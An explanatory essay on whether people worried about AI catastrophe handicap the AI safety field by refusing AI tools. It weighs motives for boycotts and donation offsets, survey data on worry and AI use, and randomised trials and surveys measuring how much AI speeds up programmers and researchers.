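# Does refusing frontier AI tools handicap the people most concerned about AI safety?

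## What does it mean to refuse AI tools for safety reasons, and why might it backfire?

Frontier AI tools are assistants and agents that run on the most capable AI models available to the public at a given time. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. As of December 2026, assistants answer questions, search and summarise research, draft text and write software. Agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing code, with little supervision. The strongest agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

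Some people think that more advanced AI could end in catastrophe. *The Problem*, an introduction to the danger published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, starts from the leading companies' stated goal of building AI general enough to do anything a human can do. The fear is that such a system would be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims nobody intended, and that people could not stop it. One expert, answering a survey by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, said that a rogue AI could take control quickly or people could gradually lose control of events, and that human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not. The researchers, policy workers and advocates who try to reduce such risks make up the AI safety field.

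People can refuse AI tools for safety reasons without thinking today's chatbots are deadly. PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful systems, answers "no" in its *FAQ* to the question of whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would kill everyone. The objection is that using the tools adds money and demand that lead to more powerful systems. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* (Dickens, 2025) sets out the steps for subscriptions to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind these tools. A subscription adds to a company's revenue, which raises its valuation and lets it raise and spend more money, some of it on more powerful systems. If this eventually produces a misaligned superintelligence, each subscriber has made it arrive slightly sooner. Dickens pays for Claude anyway, but decided to offset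 the subscription by giving a matching sum to AI safety charities. Offsetting here means donating to safety work to make up for the harm a payment is thought to do.

### Forms of refusal and the reasons for them

Abstention here means refusing to use or pay for AI tools out of concern about AI's risks. It is total if a person refuses all AI tools, and partial if they refuse only some tools, uses or payments.

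Many people refuse AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Balaam (2025), in *Why I Don't Use AI*, lists environmental damage, the exploitation of low-paid workers, biased and wrong output, and the unfair use of creative work. In *Why I don't use generative AI* (2026), an academic objects to giving more power to an industry that uses it to do harm. People like these give up the same tools as someone who fears extinction, but if they don't work on AI safety, the field loses nothing when they get less done. A count of everyone who refuses AI therefore doesn't measure the loss to AI safety.

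People who do fear catastrophe often refuse AI tools entirely as a matter of integrity, more than for any effect they expect to have. A user of LessWrong, an online forum that has long debated AI risk, argued that if someone who killed your family and got away with it ran the best restaurant in town, you wouldn't eat there, even though your business would make no difference. Another user objected that OpenAI had built ChatGPT out of recklessness, not malice. The reply was that most people would avoid a reckless killer's restaurant too. Showing that one customer has a negligible effect doesn't refute this kind of argument, because it doesn't depend on that effect.

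A milder form of refusal is to use the tools without paying for them, for the reason Dickens gives, that revenue speeds up development. Commenters on Laing (2026), *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, disagreed about whether free accounts also help the company. One argued that a free user who blocks advertisements costs OpenAI money and brings none in. Dickens was inclined to think that free users do help, because they add to the usage figures that help the company raise capital, which for now matters more than profit. Others pointed out that a company can train new models on free users' conversations. Someone who wants to avoid all this can use an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without paying the company that made it.

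Other people accept AI but refuse the newest models. Jacob1, who relied on ChatGPT for research and sympathised with PauseAI, proposed in *Using Older AI Models as a Form of Boycott* (2025) sticking to old versions so as not to add demand for new ones. A LessWrong commenter had earlier suggested delaying adoption instead. Suppose a company needs four generations of product to become a lasting success, and each generation contributes equally. Someone who holds out until the fourth withholds three quarters of their support and ends up with a tool almost as good as if they had paid all along. This calculation leaves out the work that person does unaided during the first three generations, which is a large omission if those are the years when safety work counts most.

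People who refuse a single company's tools are usually objecting to its conduct. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on how to control superhuman AI, and several forum users cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions in response. One of them moved to Claude. The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 also singles out ChatGPT, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has separately called for a boycott. Users lose very little by switching while rival products are about as good. But switching also achieves little for anyone who thinks every frontier company is racing towards the same danger, and one LessWrong user refused to pay any of them for that reason.

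Other rules cover particular tasks. Some people would use AI for work but not for entertainment, or would pay for it only if it directly helped their safety research. Matuschak (2023), who designs software tools, had begun to have ideas for systems built on language models. *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?* asks instead whether designing such systems, or just talking about them in public, would make the danger worse. Answering yes might mean "more or less giving up my career".

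Setting an example can be a reason for any of these. It is the main argument of *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a forum post from early 2023 that compares boycotting AI to being vegan. People used to tell vegans that there were too few of them to affect the market, but the number of vegans in Germany, where the writer lived, doubled between 2016 and 2020. The writer thought that dismissing an AI boycott for the same reason might prove just as mistaken. The post proposed a loose boycott, in which people who could not avoid the tools would use them as little as possible, adopt them as late as possible, and not advertise them, for instance by posting AI-generated art to a large following.

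### The fear that restraint hands power to others

The boycott proposal relied on the claim that refusing AI still put people at little disadvantage. In early 2023, the writer observed, PhD applicants were not yet competing only with people who had used AI to improve their proposals, and committees did not yet expect more polished ones. The writer thought it was worth trying to delay that change in expectations, but conceded that using AI might well soon become unavoidable for anyone who had to compete with enthusiasts. Three years later, *Why I don't use generative AI* reported that its writer, an academic, was in the minority at work.

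In reply, one commenter predicted that a boycott would create "selective pressure against the Boycotters, and in favor of LLM enthusiasts". The commenter expected the boycotters to lose their standing first and their ideas to disappear with them, and thought the same had happened when people left social media for good reasons and took those reasons with them. Another commenter criticized the comparison with veganism. Vegans can say that their diet is tasty, healthy and affordable, and very few well-paid jobs require anyone to eat meat. In a world where cooking meat was among the best-paid and most admired jobs, an animal advocate might do more good by eating enough meat to stay good at the job and spending the salary and spare time on changing the system. The commenter argued that AI is closer to that world.

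In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) wrote that it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people gave up these tools, because they would put themselves at a disadvantage in areas such as policy and alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Ladish, who works on AI risk, thought OpenAI was behaving recklessly but still paid it $20 a month. To offset the $480 the subscription was expected to cost over two years, Ladish gave $240 to each of two safety organisations.

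Also that year, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, listed three reasons for boycotting paid ChatGPT and three against, without taking a side. The reasons for a boycott were that it avoids funding a company that might help cause a catastrophe, that a visible sacrifice brings credibility, and that vegan animal activists and climate activists who don't fly set a precedent. The reasons against were that systemic change matters more, that people need to understand AI to oppose it, and that they could earn more with AI and donate the difference.

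Someone asking a question on LessWrong, also in 2023, stated the worry most clearly. They barely used AI tools, out of revulsion at the associated harms and risks, but could see that people who didn't adopt them would fall behind. They reasoned that if the worried hold back and the unworried don't, the result is a "personal responsibility vortex" that tilts the balance of power away from safety. They asked whether there was a way to use AI without adding to the danger. Some people reassured them that GPT-4 was not dangerous and that OpenAI probably lost money on heavy users. The questioner answered that their concern had always been helping the companies and adding to the pressure on everybody else to use the companies' products, rather than the tool itself.

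An opinion piece in the science magazine Undark (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. It likens refusing AI to abstinence-only sex education, arguing that avoiding AI helps to weaken the public's shared understanding of what it can do, where it fails and what its risks are. This could be true even if AI saved no one any time.

### Four claims to test

The worry about a tilt in power combines four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

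1. People who are concerned about AI abstain more than people who are not.
2. Abstaining lowers a person's output.
3. Lower output among the concerned means less influence for the safety field.
4. The loss exceeds whatever abstention achieves.

The second claim depends on uplift, U, the factor by which AI multiplies a person's useful output. A policy analyst who writes one good report a month unaided and two with AI has U = 2. If the analyst abstains, they still write one report a month, as they did before AI, so nothing seems to be missing, but they forgo the second report. In general, an abstainer forgoes 1 − 1/U of their possible output, which is half when U = 2 and a fifth when U = 1.25. For some people, U may be close to 1. One LessWrong user said in 2024 that language models answered reliably only when an ordinary search would have done just as well.

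Suppose there are 100 analysts who worry about AI and 100 who don't, all with U = 2. If ten people in each group abstain, each group writes 190 reports a month, so the worried group produces half of the total. If 40 of the worried abstain but only ten of the others do, the worried group writes 160 reports and the other group 190, so the worried group's share falls to about 46%. This is the selection effect, in which concern about AI affects who uses it, so the less concerned gain more of any advantage it brings. The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two groups' abstention rates, so surveys of who uses AI matter for the first claim. If 40 people in each group abstained, the worried group would write fewer reports than it could, but still half of the total.

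Sample selection, a separate matter despite the similar name, is a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. For example, PauseAI reports that AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome from superintelligent AI at 30% on average, while AI researchers in general put it at about 14%. As PauseAI points out, people tend to go into safety work because they already think the problem is important, and into AI research because they expect AI to do good, so either figure may partly reflect who chooses each field. Similarly, if only keen users of AI volunteer for a productivity study, its estimate of U may be too high for a reluctant user who has never practised.

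The third claim is that producing more reports leads to more influence. Sixty reports have no influence if nobody reads them. And if refusing AI made analysts more believable, one report from an analyst who refuses it might have more influence than two from an analyst who uses it.

In the comments under Ladish's post, two people argued over the fourth claim. TheoC argued that one more subscriber does serious harm even though millions already pay, because a tiny share of an enormous catastrophe is still a lot. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect which choice is better. Let D be the harm the catastrophe would do. If paying for AI raises its probability by a, and the extra safety work that AI makes possible lowers it by b, the net benefit is (b − a) × D, which is positive whenever b is larger than a. Nanda was confident that b was larger,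 since Ladish's job seemed to matter vastly more than ChatGPT's harm divided by several million users.

The algebra is right, but Nanda's estimate counts the person's whole output when it should count only the part that the tool adds. For a person with U = 1.1, that is one eleventh of what they produce. TheoC's second argument was that refusal can spread, so one person's example may matter as much as many subscriptions. Nanda doubted that the average refuser would win over more than about five people who would not have refused anyway, and thought five too few to change the result. Neither of them had data for a, for b or for the number of converts.

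## Do people who worry about AI use it less?

It depends on what worries them. In a large British survey from 2024, people who thought AI threatened human agency used it less than everyone else, while people who worried about its effect on the climate used it more. Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the AI safety field, so the evidence there is indirect.

### Worry and use among the public

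The British data come from the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker, a survey funded by the UK government. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, Stephany and Duszynski (2026) analysed answers from 9,172 adults, 4,225 in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. Among them, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for personal purposes at least once a week, which the paper counts as frequent use.

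Earlier research had mostly attributed this gap to differences in skills, confidence and occupation. Stephany and Duszynski suspected that women also gave more weight to AI's harms to society, and they found wider gaps among people who named such harms. Gaps were also wider among younger adults. The widest gap, 45.7 percentage points, was among people who thought AI was a risk to mental health and also said they understood AI well. That group is small, since only 490 people in the 2024 survey named mental health as a risk.

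The gap between men and women was wider among people who named mental health, mostly because the men in that group used AI more than other men did. In 2024, 33.4% of them were frequent users, compared with 20.4% of all men. Among women who named mental health, 13.9% were frequent users, slightly below the 14.7% of all women. A wide gap between men and women therefore doesn't mean that worry puts people off using AI.

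The useful comparison for the first claim is between people who have a given worry and people who don't. The table below takes its 2024 figures from Stephany and Duszynski's appendix, which lists AI use by type of worry. The percentages for people without each worry are approximate, calculated from the survey's totals.

| View of AI | People who hold it | Weekly personal use (everyone else) | Weekly use at work (everyone else) |
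|---|---|---|---|
| Risk: loss of human agency | 1,400 | 13.2% (19.2%) | 10.7% (15.4%) |
| Risk: lost jobs | 1,864 | 15.0% (19.0%) | 11.4% (15.7%) |
| Risk: data privacy | 1,205 | 16.4% (17.8%) | 12.6% (14.5%) |
| Risk: mental health | 490 | 22.2% (17.0%) | 16.6% (13.8%) |
| Risk: climate | 426 | 23.1% (17.0%) | 21.3% (13.4%) |
| Optimism about AI | 1,944 | 31.3% (8.5%) | 26.1% (6.2%) |

Loss of human agency comes closest to what people in AI safety fear, though the phrase could mean anything from humanity losing control of a superintelligence to people letting an app make their everyday decisions.

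Even if worry accounts for the whole difference in that row, the resulting selection effect is small. Suppose that weekly users at work have U = 2 and everyone else works unaided. AI then raises the average output of the worried group by 10.7% and that of the other group by 15.4%. If the groups were the same size, the worried would produce about 49% of the total, or about 47% if U = 5. Their share would also fall if AI use spread and the worried kept lagging in the same proportion. If 90% of the others used AI, 63% of the worried would, and at U = 2 they would produce about 46% of the total.

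Optimism predicts AI use far better than any of the worries do. Optimists were nearly four times as likely as everyone else to use AI weekly for personal purposes, and the ratio for work use was slightly higher. (The appendix gives identical figures for optimism about society and optimism about oneself, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.) This matters because the people who compete with the safety field for influence are often enthusiasts, who use AI more than people who are merely unworried. When people worried about human agency are compared with optimists, again at U = 2 and with equal groups, the worried group's share is about 47%.

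Stephany and Duszynski also tried to predict who would be a frequent user. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, each sorting people by a series of questions. The models used AI literacy, education, occupation and worries, with separate versions for each sex and three age groups. Given one frequent user and one other person, they ranked the frequent user higher 61–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Worry was the first or second most useful predictor for women in all three age groups. This shows that worry helps predict use, but not whether it goes with more use or less. The measure of worry also averaged concerns about mental health, climate, privacy and jobs, and in the table the first two go with more use and the last two with less. It didn't include concern about loss of human agency.

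Age may account for some of the gap in the first row. In 2024, 31% of people aged 25–34 used AI weekly for personal purposes, but only 7% of those aged 65–74 did. If older people are more likely to name loss of human agency as a worry, that row's figure would be lower even if the worry had no effect on use. People also reported their own use, and some may have been too embarrassed to admit it, particularly if their friends disapproved.

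The figures are old as well. Between 2023 and 2024, weekly personal use rose from 14.3% to 20.4% among men and from 9.7% to 14.7% among women. Stephany and Duszynski note that what counted as frequent use then may look modest by 2026. In 2024 it was still a sign of enthusiasm. People who still avoid AI in 2026 may have different reasons from the majority who had not yet got round to using it in 2024.

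### The reasons researchers give

Scientists have more in common with safety researchers than the general public does, and some have explained why they don't use AI. In the summer of 2025, O'Brien, Parker and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program for their research (*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, 2025). Nearly all worked at US universities, and they responded to invitations sent to mailing lists and online groups, so they are not a random sample. Those who had never tried AI for programming, or had tried it and given up, could write down why. Two of the study's researchers sorted the 210 replies into themes, and some replies fit more than one.

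Forty-five people raised ethical objections, and the same number feared that AI would stop them from developing their own skills. Forty-two had no need for AI, 41 found that it saved no time or wasted time, and 40 complained of inaccurate output. Of those with ethical objections, 25 mentioned the environment, 24 the conduct of AI companies and how they make their products, and 13 a general mistrust of AI. Fewer mentioned worse code (5), professional standards (5) and a wider loss of programming skill (2).

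Extinction and loss of control are not among these themes. O'Brien and colleagues include "broader societal risks" in their definition of ethical concerns, so an occasional reply about catastrophe might have been counted under a broader theme. Such replies can't have been common, because a theme with only two replies got its own label. The 45 ethical objectors are about 5% of all respondents. The share who refuse to use AI for programming because they fear a catastrophe must be much smaller, at least among scientists like these.

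One of the objectors wrote that the environmental and social impacts weren't "worth the small amount of time they would save me". For this person U is close to 1, so they lose almost nothing by refusing. Other ethical refusers may be in the same position. But people who dislike AI for other reasons may also underrate what it could do for them, and we can't tell from a written reply which is true.

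Academics who publicly refuse AI give much the same reasons. An *Open Letter* (2025) to universities in the Netherlands compares AI companies to the tobacco and petroleum industries and warns that chatbots erode students' ability to think. *Principles for Refusing GenAI in education* (2026), a pledge for educators on the website of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), rules out using AI to mark students' work or design courses, and objects to the "exploitation of intellectual and creative labor". In *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, Rincon (2026) does write of "high existential danger", but the danger is to research communities and academic freedom.

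Such refusals can be partial. Voxweb's *They are not using AI* (2025) quotes a philosophy student who refused to use ChatGPT for a group assignment that required it, and instead asked a friend to type in the question. The student compared this to a vegetarian avoiding a griddle that had been used for meat. The Carlson Lab's *The only reason you’ll ever need not to write with AI* (2026) announced a "blanket ban" on generative AI, but only for writing.

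Some of these objections apply more directly to using the tools than others. Someone worried about the climate can point to the electricity each query uses. An illustrator who objects to the use of copyrighted pictures can see a generated image as the product of theft, and a person worried about jobs may know the colleague whose work AI would replace. For someone who fears extinction, the harm is less direct, because payment or demand must first lead to investment, which must then lead to a more dangerous system. A free query to an old model contributes very little to this process. This may be one reason people who refuse to use AI so rarely cite fear of catastrophe.

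The Dutch academics also describe AI as overhyped, and people who think a tool is useless have a practical reason to avoid it as well as a moral one. By contrast, people who expect AI to become capable enough to take over the world are more likely to be impressed by what it can already do, so they may be more tempted to use it than other critics are.

The environment leads the ethical objections in the American survey, yet Britons who worried about the climate used AI more than average. Both findings can be true because O'Brien and colleagues heard reasons only from people who didn't use AI. Most people with a worry may keep using AI while a minority gives it up. Even in Britain, 77% of those who worried about the climate were not weekly personal users.

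Most public policy researchers who raised ethical or equity concerns about AI in a 2026 survey seem to have used it anyway. The Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), a professional society, collected 322 responses that spring. Its *2026 AI Survey Results* (2026) reports that 84% had used AI assistants for research or policy analysis in the past year, and 33% used AI tools daily or almost daily. Yet 60% named ethical or equity concerns as a barrier to adopting AI or using it more. Since only 16% hadn't used an assistant, at least 44% must have had these concerns and used one anyway, assuming the 84% and 60% figures cover the same respondents. That is nearly three quarters of those who raised concerns. However, people interested in AI were probably more likely to respond, and concerned users may still use it less than they otherwise would.

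### Use within the safety field

Existing surveys provide little evidence about people who work on catastrophic risks. To test the first claim on them, researchers would have to ask how often they use AI, whether they avoid it because of its risks, and how worried they are. They would also need a comparison group, such as AI researchers who are less worried. No published survey seems to have done all of this.

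Some surveys come close to answering this question. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) dropped the previous year's questions about language model use to keep the questionnaire short. Also, many readers of the LessWrong forum don't work on AI safety. *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* (jacquesthibs, 2022) covered people who do, but it was published in December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out.

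About 125 alignment researchers answered a survey by AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, by Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, describes questions about demographics, personality and views of the field, but not about the tools people used. About two thirds of the researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development, but they generally disagreed that alignment research should be off limits if it might also make AI more capable. People who accept that risk in their own research seem unlikely to refuse a chatbot because using it contributes, to a much smaller degree, to AI progress, although some might still refuse to pay for one.

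Berg and colleagues also asked the researchers to guess their peers' views. The researchers wrongly expected the community to see safety work and progress in AI capabilities as incompatible. They may also overestimate how many colleagues refuse to use AI tools, so their impressions are weak evidence of how common refusal is.

A LessWrong user complained of "denial, cope and refusal" about AI's abilities within the AI safety field. The user was struck by how reluctant people were to bring AI into conversations about their lives, and how ashamed they seemed of using it. But the user gave no numbers and didn't distinguish underrating AI from declining to use it. Two people who replied were not refusing to use AI for work. One, a self-described "hardcore doomer", used Claude to write software but grumbled about the quality of its code. The other recommended using AI for particular tasks with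 a clear benefit but not for amusement, because it might become addictive.

LessWrong users have also guessed how common AI use is among people who write for the site. One was about 60% confident that most of these writers used language models daily or nearly so. Another put the share at 25–45%, and a third thought it was probably under 40%, adding that people in California tend to overestimate how fast others take up new tools. Even if the lowest guess is right, many of the remaining writers may use the models weekly. The guesses cover writers on all subjects, not just AI safety.

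The signs of heavy use are clearer. Staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, use coding agents, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety work, has started using AI in its own operations. A former part-time worker at a small effective altruism charity described using ChatGPT more and more for grant proposals, reports and early programme ideas. Some employees of AI companies build AI systems even though they think the risk of extinction is high. OpenAI and Anthropic staff were among the alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey.

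These examples show that people can worry seriously about AI and still use it heavily, but they don't show how common either is. People unwilling to contribute to AI development don't take jobs at AI companies, so counting those companies' staff would miss them. METR needs engineers who can work with the latest models. Someone who writes about policy or organises protests can refuse AI more easily than someone whose job is to test it, and PauseAI's supporters may well refuse more often than METR's staff. If so, the first claim could be true of advocates but not of technical researchers. The scientists' survey provides slight evidence of a similar divide by occupation, since researchers in computer and information science used AI for programming more than those in any other discipline.

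Probably only a minority of technical safety researchers abstain from AI tools entirely. It is harder to say whether they abstain more than other AI researchers. If almost everyone at the AI companies uses the tools, even a small minority of refusers in the safety field would create a gap in use. If one tenth of safety researchers refused and nobody in an equally large group on the other side did, the safety researchers would produce about 49% of the combined output at U = 2 and about 48% at U = 5. At these levels of uplift, the gap in use would have to be several times larger to shift the balance much.

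### Does worry reduce use, or does use reduce worry?

The argument about lost influence relies on the assumption that people avoid AI because they worry about it. Some clearly do. The scientists who cited the environment gave their worry as the reason, as did the LessWrong questioner who avoided AI out of revulsion at its harms. But someone who has never had much use for AI may find it easy to think of principles for not using it.

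Using AI could also change how much people worry about it. People who work with it every day may find it less frightening as they get used to its mistakes, or may come to depend on it and be less willing to hear bad news about it. Either would produce the same survey pattern, with fewer worried people among users. But someone who watches an agent finish a day's programming may become more alarmed about where the technology is heading. The self-described doomer who coded with Claude found the latest models both badly flawed and "terrifyingly impressive if you're paying attention".

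A third possibility is that worry about the climate and AI use go together because something else, such as knowledge of AI, increases both. In the British survey, 38.5% of people who said they could explain AI in detail used it weekly for personal purposes, compared with 17.5% of everyone. Knowledgeable people may also be more likely to have heard about the electricity that data centres use, which could make them worry more about the climate.

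Stephany and Duszynski matched people from 2023 with people of the same age, sex, education and occupation from 2024, then checked whether AI use was higher in 2024. Among women aged 18–35, it was higher in 34% of the pairs in which the woman from 2024 was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, and in 14% of the other pairs. For young men the figures were 38% and 22%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison didn't follow the same people over time, and the researchers say it doesn't establish a cause. Optimism may lead people to use AI, or using AI may make them more optimistic.

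A better study would follow the same people for a year or two and measure their worry and AI use several times. An experiment would be more convincing. To test whether use affects worry, researchers could offer a random half of a group of non-users a free subscription and some training, then ask everyone about AI risk again six months later. To test whether worry affects use, they could give a random half of another group a persuasive account of the risks, then track how much everyone uses AI.

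The advice that safety organisations should give depends on whether using AI makes people worry less about it. In the earlier example of the analysts, the worried group wrote 160 reports a month, about 46% of the total, because 40 of its members abstained from AI and only ten of the others did. If all 40 take up AI and stay worried, the group writes 200 of 390 reports, about 51%. If all 40 take up AI but ten of them stop worrying as a result and join the other group, the worried group writes 180 reports and the other group writes 210. The worried group then writes more reports than before, but its share is again about 46%.

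## How much work does a researcher lose by not using AI?

A researcher who spends most of the week writing code probably gives up about a quarter of their possible output by refusing AI, and perhaps as much as two thirds. A mathematician or theorist may give up only about an eighth. Nobody seems to have measured the loss for policy work, which many people in the safety field do.

Researchers have measured AI's effect in minutes per task, hours saved per week and code changes per month. Converting these results to uplift, U, makes them comparable. If AI cuts the time a job takes by 20%, U is 1/0.8, or 1.25. If someone produces 30% more in the same time, U is 1.3. A value below 1 means that AI makes a person less productive. U is meant to measure useful output, but most studies measure speed or volume, and people can work much faster without producing much more that is useful.

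### Trials with programmers

Randomised trials give the most reliable estimates because they assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI. The most relevant ones involve programmers. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled three field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which a random subset of 4,867 developers received an assistant that suggested code as they typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks, so U was about 1.26, though the data were consistent with values from about 1.06 to 1.46. Less experienced developers gained more.

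*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a smaller trial by the non-profit METR, which became better known because AI slowed people down. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that job. The 246 jobs averaged two hours, and those with AI allowed took 19% longer, which gives a U of about 0.84.

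The trial's setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers already knew them well. Only 44% of the programmers had previously used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. The models, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might well speed up the same people on the same projects, so 0.84 is not a reliable estimate for late 2026.

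The programmers' mistaken beliefs about their own speed may matter for longer. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, a U of 1.32. After finishing, they still thought it had cut their time by 20%, a U of 1.25. The measured U was 0.84, so they overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%, both a U of about 1.6.

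METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and gives reasons not to trust them.

| Group | Change in time with AI | U | Range of U that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% more | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
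| Late 2025, 10 returning programmers | 18% less | 1.22 | 0.92–1.61 |
| Late 2025, 47 new programmers | 4% less | 1.04 | 0.92–1.18 |

Neither late-2025 result rules out that AI had no effect, but both probably understate its benefit because the trial lost some of the people who expected to gain most from AI. By then many programmers had got used to agents, and more of them refused to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

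The programmers who did take part also chose which tasks to submit. When METR (2026) asked them, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. A participant in the original trial also said they had held back work that seemed too daunting without AI.

A trial can miss most of the uplift if programmers hold back a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has nine ordinary jobs that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 110 hours by hand and 88.4 hours with AI, so U is 1.24. If the programmer submits only the nine ordinary jobs, the trial measures a U of 1.04.

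METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. People used to AI find working without it slow and unpleasant, and $50 makes up for less of that than $150, so the cut was most likely to drive away those who valued AI most. METR thinks rising expectations of AI did more to put people off, but that lower pay probably contributed. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare, since the ten who came back may differ from the six who didn't.

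Other problems arose during the work. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long the agent's task had taken them.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate the effect of the missing tasks and people. TFD estimated that AI cut the time by 6% across the whole sample, for a U of 1.06. The saving was 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the programmers were missing, and that they resembled those with the largest savings in the data. This raised the overall saving to 20%, or a U of 1.25. The assumptions deliberately favour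 a large effect, but if nobody submitted jobs like the one that shrinks from 20 hours to two, the estimate can't account for them.

The trial's loss of AI enthusiasts matters less for estimating what an abstainer would gain from AI, because someone willing to work half the time without it is probably more like a potential abstainer than someone who won't take part on those terms. The loss of the tasks best suited to AI is a bigger problem, because abstainers also have 20-hour tasks to do.

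The tools have improved a lot since those trials. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, and randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or its newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The pilot doesn't give a value for U because nobody worked without AI. But if Opus 4.6 was no worse than having no AI, U for this task was at least 1.8 with Fable 5. This is only one task, though, and optimising a script is the kind of narrow, measurable job AI does best.

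### Why speed overstates value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported doing their tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced with AI, the median answer was 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording. One version asked how long it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's.

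Part of the gap arises because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might spend 36 hours of a 40-hour week on their usual work without AI, and four hours building a website with an agent. Building the website by hand would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours. The whole week's work would then have taken 156 hours, so the researcher seems to be working 3.9 times as fast. But they would never have built the website without AI. If it is worth as much as eight hours of their usual work, they have produced 44 hours' worth of value in 40 hours, and U is 1.1.

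METR (2026) expresses this as a pair of limits:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are those a person would do without AI, and new tasks are those they do when they have it. In the example, uplift is 1 on the old tasks and 3.9 on the new ones, and the gain in value is 1.1. A person with AI can always stick to the old tasks, so if they choose sensibly, the gain in value is at least as large as the uplift on the old tasks. It is smaller than the uplift on the new tasks, because without AI they would do something more useful than spend 120 hours on a website. METR's trials measured uplift on tasks somewhere between old and new, because programmers chose them when they already had AI but knew they might have to work without it.

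New tasks are a sizeable part of the work. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who reported a productivity boost of 50%, or a U of 1.5, and said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. Some of this extra work may be important research that previously took too much effort, and some may be like the website. An abstainer loses both, but only the important research matters much.

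The METR survey also relies on self-reports, which can be inaccurate. If respondents overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in the early-2025 trial did, their true U was between 0.9 and 1.3. This correction is crude, since it comes from 16 people who were mostly new to their main tool, while the survey respondents had used AI for programming for 19 months on average. Looking back, the respondents gave a median estimate of 1.3 for March 2025, close to the uplift the 16 programmers believed they were getting while AI was slowing them down.

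METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured, so they may have been more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. Their work might also suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff were more realistic. It also looked closely at seven people who answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. Two had public work that could be checked, and METR was confident that both had exaggerated.

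The sample isn't representative either. Only about 2% of people invited by email responded, and those with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. On the other hand, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. A worker whose U is 1.4 would lose 29% of their output without AI, so the two answers agree. METR treats this as weak evidence, because employers gain most of the value of extra work and an AI model guessed the salaries.

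### From more code to finished work

Records of what programmers produced avoid the problem of faulty beliefs. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues have accepted). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

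He and colleagues attribute only part of this to individual developers' use of AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is 1.46. Two stricter methods gave about 1.14 and 1.18 for the average effect of adoption, but these probably understate a gain that grows with use. All the methods leave out anything that helped the whole company, such as automated code reviewers, so a developer there who didn't use AI would still have benefited from some of the increase.

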